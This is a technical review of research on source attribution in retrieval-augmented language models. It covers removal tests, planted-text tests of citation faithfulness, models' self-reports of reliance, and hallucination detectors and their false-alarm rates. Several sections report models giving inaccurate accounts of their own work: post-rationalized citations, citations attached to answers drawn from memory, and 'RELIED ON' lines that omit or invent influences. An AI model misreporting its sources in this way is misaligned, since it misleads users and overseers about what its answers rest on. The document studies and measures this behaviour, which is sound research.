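ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B, the only model it was tested on, which is no better than guessing. The most successful comparison, like MIRAGE's first step, removes all the passages and looks at individual tokens. So the better results come from measuring at the right word, not from avoiding removal. But a user wouldn't know in advance which word to check. When the software had to pick the most suspicious number in each answer itself, the score for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

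Most of this signal comes from the run without the passages. On the five larger models, the change in the model's uncertainty about the number when the passages are removed scores 0.77 on average, the same as its uncertainty without the passages. Comparing the two runs therefore adds nothing to a graded closed-book test, which measures how confidently the model knows the fact.

Knowing the fact does make an answer from memory more likely. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original number in 13.2% of the cases where it could produce that number unaided, and in 2.9% of the others. But among the facts the model already knew, where a user would most need help telling the sources apart, the score fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their signal measures what the model knew rather than which source it used.

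## Do a model's own citations show what it used?

Testing whether a model used a document by removing or replacing it requires extra runs of the model, and sometimes access to its output probabilities. Many products already show a citation after each sentence, written by the model itself. If those citations reliably showed which document the model used, no other test would be necessary.

### What makes a citation faithful

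Wallat and colleagues call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The system retrieved *a* and gave it to the model.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The last condition separates a faithful citation from one that is only correct. A model may produce an answer first and attach a fitting citation afterward, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's example, a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document to cite. It might pick one about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it, and a reader who opens that document will see that it doesn't support the answer. But if the model picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct and the reader can't tell that the model didn't use the document.

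The definition doesn't specify what counts as a causal effect when the document and memory would each have been enough. Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is somewhat abstract, and derive two conditions that a faithful citation must meet. The first is that altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its answer or reach the same answer another way, for example from memory. This is hard to test from outside, because a model can meet the condition and still give the same answer. The second, which is easier to test, is that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same.

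### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested this second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained for RAG. They used questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages each:

1. The model answers the question with citations.
2. The experimenters take a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
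3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The experimenters check whether it now cites that passage for the statement.

| Passage that received the words | Question-answer pairs | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

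The percentages cover only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63–70% of the total. For random documents, the statement reappeared in 936 reruns, and the model cited the planted passage in 116 of them, or about 9% of all 1,344 pairs.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure comes from a test designed to provoke the error, so it is weak evidence of how often the error happens in normal use. If an altered passage was on the right topic, it may have supported the statement even before the change. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so the new citation may have been added to the original one instead of replacing it. The experiment had no comparison run without the planted words, so it can't show how many of these citations the words caused.

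### The same test with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added the missing comparison, using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

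To isolate the effect of the planted words, they calculated

P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted).

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by design. Removing the added words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always picked its most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. For random passages, the researchers had to run the control, and the four models they tested cited the unaltered passage in 0.2% of cases.

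The table shows the difference for the Qwen model, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Relevant but uncited | Random | Cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The last column counts only citations attached to the sentence the words came from. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited the planted passage in 79–90% of cases, but the control rate is 100% because the experimenters had chosen passages that the model already cited. That raw rate therefore doesn't measure post-rationalization. Even with the narrower count, only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate in this column. Wallat and colleagues also describe counting citations for the selected statement, so the 100% control rate doesn't automatically discredit their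 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan also dropped the filter on whether the planted words reappeared. They found that the same words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, because the model repeated itself.

The paper reports that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on the three datasets based on Wikipedia. The combined figure for relevant but uncited passages is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. That figure is the share of citations that four planted words could move, not the share that were unfaithful before the words were added. The rate was far lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text, with the same model and prompt, so no single rate describes the model.

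Commercial systems usually choose tokens partly at random, so a citation can change even when the input stays the same. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, replayed recorded web searches by GPT-5.4 and found that 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular document changed between identical runs. Those documents supported the fact in question, so decisions about random passages would change less often. A planted-text test on such a system would still need repeated runs both with and without the planted words.

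### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether models learn to cite faithfully when developers train them to search and answer well. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from the same Qwen model. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer.

None of the agents improved detectably. Compared with the original model, the share of citations that moved to relevant but uncited passages changed by −1.6 to +4.3 points. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since agents lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

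The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which is large enough to halve the original model's rate on Natural Questions. It could therefore have missed a smaller but useful improvement. The researchers also switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents may cite differently when they choose what to read.

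### What a moved citation proves

The model named Heath Ledger before anybody added his name to the cartoon summary, so that passage can't have produced the original answer. When the name was added, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, so the citation was evidently based on matching words rather than on what caused the answer.

But this doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him both times and then labelled it wrongly the second time. A wrong label would still mislead the reader about the answer's source, but the model would have used its documents. The planted-text test can't distinguish a wrongly labelled answer from one that came from memory.

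Even the conclusion about the label has an exception. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained the claim's words, so citing it could count as following instructions. The model might also have copied "Heath Ledger" from the planted words in the second run, and the new citation would then correctly identify the cause of that answer. Blocking the model's attention to those words while it writes the name would help test this.

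### Do answers from memory carry citations?

A model could signal that it had answered from memory by leaving out the citation. Abbas and colleagues checked this in their substitution test on numbers. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers kept the old number and so counted as coming from memory. The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. These are the results for the other four:

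| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, with a citation | Answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The presence of a citation therefore gave almost no information about whether an answer came from the documents or from memory. For example, Qwen2.5 7B still cited two passages when it kept the original date for the Seljuk Empire.

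Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with what it has written. That can't be quite right for these answers, because the edits had removed the old number from every passage. The models more likely cited passages on the right subject without checking the date. With unedited passages, the same behavior would produce a citation that looks perfect.

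These rates are lower than the 12–57% on Command R+, but Abbas and colleagues rightly say that the two tests detect different failures. Their own test detects answers produced without the passages, while planting text detects citations attached without support. None of these studies ran both tests on the same answers, which would show how often a citation that moves belongs to an answer from memory.

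### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied either a sentence with the answer or an unrelated sentence. The prompt told the model to add "[1]" only if it had used the document. The researchers then copied internal activity between the two runs and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop after the answer.

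The decision to cite depended partly on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activity at "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. One might expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from.

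The researchers conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs parallel to answering. They didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so this is still a hypothesis. Their interventions do show that citing and answering can be changed separately. When they amplified the components that favoured citing, by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers remained almost as accurate.

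Matching names would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But in this experiment, the document that named the subject also contained the answer, so matching names was a good guide to relevance. A harder test would supply a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The study also covers only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

The model may still contain better information about the source of its answer than its citations show, such as the trace Afendulev and colleagues found behind its replies to direct questions about the source.

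### Checking citations by removing what they cite

If a citation is faithful, removing the cited passage should often change the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one retrieved document at a time and measures how much the answer's wording and citations change. In a worked example about the nationalities of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, one of the cited documents had only a weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output.

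Much of this gap comes from the method. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, unless the scores are very low. The system retrieves ten documents, so at least five will normally count as influential whatever the model did. It cites at most two, so at least three of those five will be uncited. The researchers also turned off the removal test for their main run of 7,405 questions, so they have no general rate.

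Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to improve citations instead. For a statement *r*, a set of cited sentences *E* and the full context *C*, they calculate

reward = log p(*r* | *E* alone) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*).

The reward is high if the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences but not from the rest of the context. The software samples ten possible citations for each statement, keeps the one with the highest reward, and can then train the model to prefer such citations. On a benchmark of long documents, this raised the citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100.

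That score measures whether GPT-4o judges that the cited sentences support the statement, so it doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. Like other removal tests, the reward also helps little with facts the model remembers, because every possible citation then scores close to zero.

### Training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They checked this line by asking the question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer the information suggested, but gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or had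 not given it originally.

Eleven frontier models did poorly when the information was a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Their balanced accuracy was 0.50–0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. This measure averages the share of influential suggestions they credited and the share of other suggestions they left uncredited. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

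These results may not apply to retrieved documents, and the one test on passages found the opposite error. When given passages that argued for false answers to science questions, Qwen3 8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it didn't. A credit was therefore weak evidence that the passage had influenced the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models on their own answers, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. The share of influential passages that Qwen3 8B credited fell to 86–92%, and the share of non-influential ones fell much further, to 21–38%. The passages came from a benchmark that the researchers hadn't used in training, so the model had learned more than a fixed response to familiar wording. However, training on user suggestions alone made the reports on passages worse.

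Because the training labels come from a removal test, a model that copied an answer it would have remembered anyway learns to write "none". In a sample of 50 cases where the trained model was marked wrong for crediting supplied information of various kinds, it would have given the same answer without that information in 48. Some of those 48 credits may have been accurate reports of use. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer, and that a user could mistake "RELIED ON: none" for proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

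## Can a system reliably flag answers that ignore their sources?

A warning that an answer ignores its documents could mean either that the documents don't support the answer or that they played no part in producing it. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory and the document also supports that answer, only the second kind of warning should go off. Only the first kind should go off if the model takes "Hamburg" from the passage about the city's harbour. Most detectors for RAG look for unsupported answers, which is called "hallucination detection", and a few try to find them by measuring how much the model relied on its memory.

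### What the benchmarks label

Many of these detectors use RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered questions, summarised news articles and turned structured records into text. Annotators marked the words that the source material didn't support, and an answer with any marked words counts as a hallucination. *Grounding Probes* reports that 34.9% of the test answers are hallucinations by this rule, ranging from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. The labels don't record where a model got any of its statements.

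A newer benchmark, TRIVIA+, has the same kind of labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) includes its full instructions to annotators. If an article contains a well-known falsehood and the answer repeats it, annotators must mark the sentence as supported. In one example from the instructions, the article mentions only "Docter", while the answer gives his full name, Pete Docter, and his job as chief creative officer of Pixar. The correct label is "not mentioned". The extra details probably came from the model's memory, so in this case the label happens to flag an answer that drew on memory. But if the article had included Docter's full name and job, the label would have been "supported", even if the model had recalled both.

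Even judging whether a document supports an answer is hard when the document is long. After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, so each sentence received up to six votes.

A detector can do well on labels like RAGTruth's without any information about how the model produced its answer. The probe in *Grounding Probes* reads only the hidden states of an outside observer model, yet it reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.879–0.894 on RAGTruth with four observers. A high score on RAGTruth therefore doesn't prove that a detector can tell whether the model used the documents or its memory.

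### How ReDeEP scores an answer

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to detect hallucinations by measuring the two sources separately. Their method reads the answering model's internals in four steps:

1. For each token of the answer, software finds the 10% of document tokens that a chosen attention head attends to most. It averages their last-layer hidden states into a vector *e* and compares this with the answer token's own last-layer hidden state *x*. The *external context score* is the cosine similarity

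   E = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖),

   which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

2. For a chosen feed-forward layer, the software applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer. This gives two sets of word probabilities, *q*₁ and *q*₂, with average *m*. The *parametric knowledge score* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

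   P = ½ KL(*q*₁ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q*₂ ‖ *m*),

   which is 0 if the layer changes nothing and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

3. The token's hallucination score is the weighted difference

   H = α Σ P − β Σ E,

   where the first sum covers the chosen layers and the second covers the chosen heads.

4. The answer's score is the average of H over its tokens.

This example uses invented numbers, with one layer, one head, α = 1 and β = 0.6. A token with P = 0.1 and E = 0.8 scores 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.38. A token with P = 0.4 and E = 0.3 scores 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, so it looks more like a hallucination. An answer made up of these two tokens scores their average, −0.08.

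A second version works on segments of text instead of tokens. It uses attention to pair each segment of the answer with a segment of the document, then uses a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how similar the two are. Its external context score is therefore mostly a comparison of texts.

Sun and colleagues chose the heads and layers by studying Llama 2 7B's answers in the RAGTruth training set. For 1,006 of its 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average in answers without hallucinations. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, although the correlation was moderate (0.41). Late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated answers.

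They tested the method on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller collection whose supplied documents are accurate. The table shows the AUC, with the best result from the other methods they tried on RAGTruth in the last column.

| Answering model | RAGTruth, by token | RAGTruth, by segment | Dolly, by token | Dolly, by segment | Best other method, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.729 |
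| Llama 2 13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.709 |

For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP beat the runner-up, RAGAS, by less than two points. RAGAS has GPT-4o mini split the answer into claims and check each against the document.

### Do ReDeEP's scores measure the source?

To test whether the chosen components have a causal effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. In a separate test, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of supported answers much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did.

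So these components matter for producing supported answers. But the experiment measured only how likely a given answer was, not whether the model used its memory instead. The experiment also doesn't validate the scores, because neither kind of component handles only one source. For example, a feed-forward layer that helps the model use the document would also raise the parametric score.

Another of their checks came close to the hard case for source attribution, using supported answers that Llama 2 7B could also produce without the documents. These answers had higher external context scores and lower parametric scores than hallucinated answers, which the researchers took as further support for their account. The model may well have copied these answers from the documents, but it could also have recalled them, and two scores that respond only to whether an answer is supported would give the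 same result. Because nobody knows which source the model used, these cases can't validate a measure of it.

Many of the hallucinations also didn't come from simply ignoring the document. For hallucinated answers, the researchers found the part of the document that received the most attention and used GPT-4o to check whether it was the relevant part. GPT-4o classified it as relevant in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model mostly found the right information but failed to carry it into the answer.

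The parametric score also adds little to the token version. On RAGTruth, the external context score alone reached an AUC of 0.723–0.804, and adding the parametric score raised this by 0.9 to 1.9 points. It helped the segment version more, adding 3.6 to 10.1 points.

Chen and colleagues reran ReDeEP on test answers from RAGTruth. When Llama 2 7B processed its own 450 answers, the AUC was 0.747. When it processed all 2,700, most of which other models had written, the AUC was 0.737. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell more, from 0.798 to 0.727. Llama's internals can't show how GPT-4 produced an answer, so most of what ReDeEP detects must be a relation between the answer and the document. The true drops in AUC may be somewhat larger, because the six models hallucinate at different rates, which makes their pooled answers easier to rank.

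### Later detectors

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's formula but replaces both scores. The new scores use semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Sampling many answers is slow, so a linear probe estimates the entropy from a single hidden state. The external score compares the estimate for an answer token with the estimates for the document tokens it attends to. The parametric score is the change in the estimate across a feed-forward layer.

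Wang reports accuracy gains of more than 3% over ReDeEP, but in the published results for three models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five comparisons and fell by 1.2 points in the sixth. The AUC barely changed in three comparisons and rose by about two points in the others. Semantic entropy is also an odd way to identify an answer's source, because a model can be uncertain about an answer from the document and confident about one from memory.

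*FACTUM* (2026) criticises ReDeEP for treating attention and feed-forward layers as independent and for using imprecise proxies for their contributions. It adds a measure of how well the two kinds of layers' outputs align, and uses it to detect wrong citations in long answers. Whether a citation is correct is a different question from whether the model got the statement from the cited document.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different approach with a detector called RAGLens. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a hidden state into a long list of features, most of which are inactive for any one token. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. RAGLens works as follows:

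1. The model processes the document, the question and the finished answer, and the autoencoder translates its hidden states at one layer.
2. For each feature, the software keeps the highest value that occurs anywhere in the answer.
3. It ranks the features by how much information they give about the hallucination label, and keeps the best ones.
4. A simple model adds up their effects: log-odds of a hallucination = *b* + *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …, where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the feature values and each *f* is a curve learned from the labels.

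Because the features' effects on the score add up, a user can see which ones raised it. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times. In one example, it became active when an answer gave somebody's age as 34, although the document didn't mention an age. The feature can't show whether the model remembered the age or made it up.

RAGLens beat ReDeEP in all four comparisons that Xiong and colleagues report. On RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.841 against ReDeEP's 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, and 0.896 against 0.824 for Llama 2 13B. On Dolly, the AUCs for the same two models were 0.876 against 0.795 and 0.857 against 0.842. Some of this advantage is expected because RAGLens learns a whole classifier from labelled answers, while ReDeEP uses labels only to choose its heads, layers and weights.

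Detectors that read a different model's internals do about as well as those that read the answering model's own. The probe from *Grounding Probes* used the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B and scored 0.842 on RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B and 0.916 on those from Llama 2 13B. Qwen is newer and slightly larger, so this isn't a clean comparison. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) also had outside models read finished answers, and every set-up beat ReDeEP's published AUC by 6.5 to 10.3 points, even with small models. If the answering model's internals held extra information that mattered for these labels, a detector that reads them should have a clear advantage, but none has shown up so far.

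### Comparison with a plain check of the text

Another way to catch unsupported answers is to compare them directly with the document. *Grounding Probes* and Chen et al. both tested detectors on all 2,700 RAGTruth test answers, so their results can go in one table.

| Detector | What it reads | Trained on RAGTruth labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | The texts | No | 0.663 |
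| ReDeEP with Llama 2 7B | Llama's internals as it reads the texts | Only to choose settings | 0.737 |
| LettuceDetect, a text classifier | The texts | Yes | 0.864 |
| Grounding Probe with Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen's hidden states as it reads the texts | Yes | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect and Grounding Probe, averaged | Both | Yes | 0.924 |

MiniCheck, the ready-made entailment model, did no better than a rule that flags long answers. Answer length alone gives an AUC of 0.664, because longer answers have more room for an unsupported statement. But LettuceDetect, which also reads only the texts, did far better than ReDeEP, which uses the model's internals. Training on similar labelled answers, rather than access to those internals, apparently mattered most.

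A strong general-purpose model can also do this check without fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the article, the question and the answer, and asked whether the article supported everything in the answer. On TRIVIA+, this reached an AUC of 0.766, close to the 0.777 of a Mistral 7B model they had fine-tuned for the task. ReDeEP reached 0.593 with Llama 2 7B and 0.600 with Llama 2 13B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would presumably do better.

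There is little reason, then, to start with ReDeEP for detecting unsupported answers. The best argument for reading the answering model's internals is that they might show when the model recalled an answer that the document also supports. These benchmarks count such an answer as correct, so a detector that flagged it would score lower.

### Do detectors work on new data and new models?

ReDeEP's poor result on TRIVIA+ has several possible causes. The documents are much longer, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. ReDeEP stores the attention between every pair of tokens, which required more than the available 95 gigabytes of memory for 14% of answers with the smaller model and 22% with the larger one. These answers received a default score of 0.5. TRIVIA+ also contains no answers by Llama models, so ReDeEP only processed text written by other models.

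The default scores probably explain only part of the drop. If the answers with default scores ranked no better than chance, the AUC would fall from 0.737 to about 0.68 for the smaller model and from 0.727 to about 0.64 for the larger, but the actual results were lower. Long documents were hard for every detector that Chen and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 score fell from 0.73 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000, and the prompted Claude model's fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

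ReDeEP also has settings that must be retuned for new data. For Llama 2 13B, the segment version used nine heads and β = 1.8 on RAGTruth, but eleven heads and β = 0.2 on Dolly. The relative weight of the two sources changed by a factor of nine between two collections of English documents, so it is hard to treat the weights as a property of the model.

Xiong and colleagues tested directly how well RAGLens transfers. They trained it on one collection and tested it on the others, here with Llama 2 7B:

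| Trained on | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on AggreFact | AUC on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers three tasks, transferred fairly well. The one trained on AggreFact, which covers only one task, scored close to chance on RAGTruth, and below chance (0.467) with Llama 2 13B. Transfer also varied between tasks within RAGTruth. A detector trained on summaries reached 0.825 on question answering, but one trained on text written from structured records reached only 0.539 on summaries.

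The Grounding Probe also transferred unevenly to another collection, HaluEval, scoring 0.837–0.943 for question answering but only 0.643–0.704 for summaries. The question-answering scores may overstate the probe's ability, because a model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request. Chen and colleagues found such errors far easier to detect than natural ones. Their fine-tuned detector reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.66–0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+.

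A detector trained on one model's hidden states works much worse on another's. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, then tested each one on the other models. All did well on the model they were trained on and fell close to chance on the others. This isn't surprising, since the same position in the hidden states means different things in different models.

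### How many flags would be right?

A detector's accuracy figure can make its flags seem more reliable than they are, because most answers probably don't ignore their sources. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which ignore the documents, and a detector is right 92% of the time on both kinds of answer. It catches 46 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags 8% of the other 950, which is 76 answers. Only 46 of its 122 flags, or about 38%, are correct.

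If the detector is right 72.4% of the time on both kinds of answer, it catches about 36 of the 50 and raises about 262 false alarms, so about 12% of its flags are correct. The two accuracies come from Brink and colleagues, whose probe scored 92% when the passage was random and 72.4% when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. They measured both only on answers from memory, so applying them to the other answers is an assumption.

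In general, if a share *r* of answers ignore the documents, and the detector is right on a share *a* of both kinds, the share of flags that are right is

*a r* / [*a r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)].

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on *r*, the share of answers that come from memory, which nobody knows for most systems. In the substitution test by Abbas and colleagues, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers counted as coming from memory, depending on the model. If a detector is right 92% of the time, 12% of its flags would be correct at the lower rate and 68% at the higher rate.

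For nine out of ten flags to be right in the first example, a detector that still caught 46 answers could raise only five false alarms, so it would have to be right on 99.5% of the answers that did use the documents. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more of the answers it is meant to catch.

The published detectors have the same problem, even though they look for unsupported answers. The Grounding Probe's F1 score at its normal threshold was 0.74–0.76 on all of RAGTruth, but only about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which roughly one in ten was unsupported. When Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP with Llama 2 13B on TRIVIA+, it caught 95.7% of the unfaithful answers, but only 36.8% of its flags were right. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are unfaithful, so flagging every answer would have been right almost as often.

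### Limits in practice

The first obstacle is access to the model's internals, which ReDeEP, RAGLens and the AttriWiki probe need, so they can't work on closed models. An outside checker can, but it detects only whether the documents support the answer. With some closed models, it is also possible to remove or alter the document and see whether the answer changes.

Each detector is also specific to one reading model, and changing that model's numerical precision can affect the detector's performance. *Grounding Probes* reports that the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the reading model was accidentally loaded at a different precision from the one used in training.

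Long answers often mix sources. Chen and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The document supports the date, the place and the claim that the battle was a turning point, but it doesn't contain the figure of over 50,000 casualties. Under the benchmark's rules, that figure makes the whole answer unfaithful. A single source label for the whole answer would be wrong whether it named the document or the model's memory. ReDeEP averages over all tokens, so it could also miss a single remembered number in a long answer. Labeling each statement separately would be better, but Brink and colleagues say their method struggles when an answer contains no clear name to examine.

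Detection is harder when a model writes reasoning text before it answers, as many current models do. The model may recall "Berlin" from memory while reasoning and then copy it into the final answer. A detector that looks only at the final answer would find copying, although the fact came from memory. To avoid this mistake, the detector would have to trace each fact back through the reasoning to the place where it first appeared. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, which didn't write long reasoning before they answered, so results on it are weak evidence of how well a detector handles this problem.

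Systems that call a model several times have a similar problem. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts facts from conversations, decides which to keep, and later answers from the stored notes. In one case, Qwen3 0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. A later answer could follow the notes and still be wrong. ReDeEP and RAGLens examine a single call, so they would miss the step that caused the error. Mao and colleagues' method identified the faulty step in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the steps.

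Most evidence about detectors that use the answering model's internals comes from models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model discussed here has 13 billion. Frontier models store many more facts, so they have more opportunities to answer from memory when the document states the same fact. How well these detectors would work on frontier models is unknown.

### What a flag could trigger

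A flag that is right 38% of the time can still be useful. In the first illustration, a person who checked only the flagged answers would read 122 instead of 1,000 and find 46 of the 50 that ignored the documents. This may be worthwhile for medical or legal answers, but it would be too expensive for most products. If the flag were right only 12% of the time, the person would have to read nearly 300 answers to find 36 that ignored the documents.

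A system can tolerate more false alarms when responding to a flag takes less work. Brink and colleagues suggest using a flag to trigger a closer check or a second retrieval. A second retrieval makes sense if the first set of documents didn't contain the answer. If the right passage was already there, it would be better to ask the model again and point it to that passage.

The system can also prompt the model to revise a flagged answer. Xiong and colleagues tried this on 450 answers by Llama 2 7B. People judged 45 of them, and the number with hallucinations fell from 32 (71%) to 28 (62%) when the model received only RAGLens's verdict, and to 25 (56%) when RAGLens also identified the suspicious words. When GPT-4o was the judge, the share fell less, from 37.8% to 36.4% and 34.2%. The comparison doesn't include answers that the model revised without a verdict, so some of the improvement may come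 from having a second attempt.

Sun and colleagues also change the model's computation while it generates an answer. On RAGTruth, when a token's score passed a threshold, they multiplied the output of the copying heads by five and the output of the chosen feed-forward layers by 0.2. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers more truthful overall. However, a system with many false alarms would also alter many answers that needed no correction.

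These responses help little when the model remembered an answer that the document also supports. A person comparing the answer with the document will find nothing wrong, and a revision will probably leave the answer unchanged. But the owner of the documents can test for this case directly. For example, a shop with a 30-day refund period can put a policy with a 14-day period into a test copy of the system and see whether the answer changes. The test shows whether the system would follow a new policy, which is what the shop needs to know, though it doesn't prove where the original answer came from.

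A flag shouldn't automatically block an answer, because answering from memory is sometimes right. The retrieved documents may be irrelevant, out of date or deliberately false, or the user may have asked the model to check a doubtful article against what it knows. The system could answer a general question from memory and say that the documents don't contain the answer. But if the question is about a refund policy or a contract, it should say that it couldn't find the answer, because a plausible guess about the terms is of little use.
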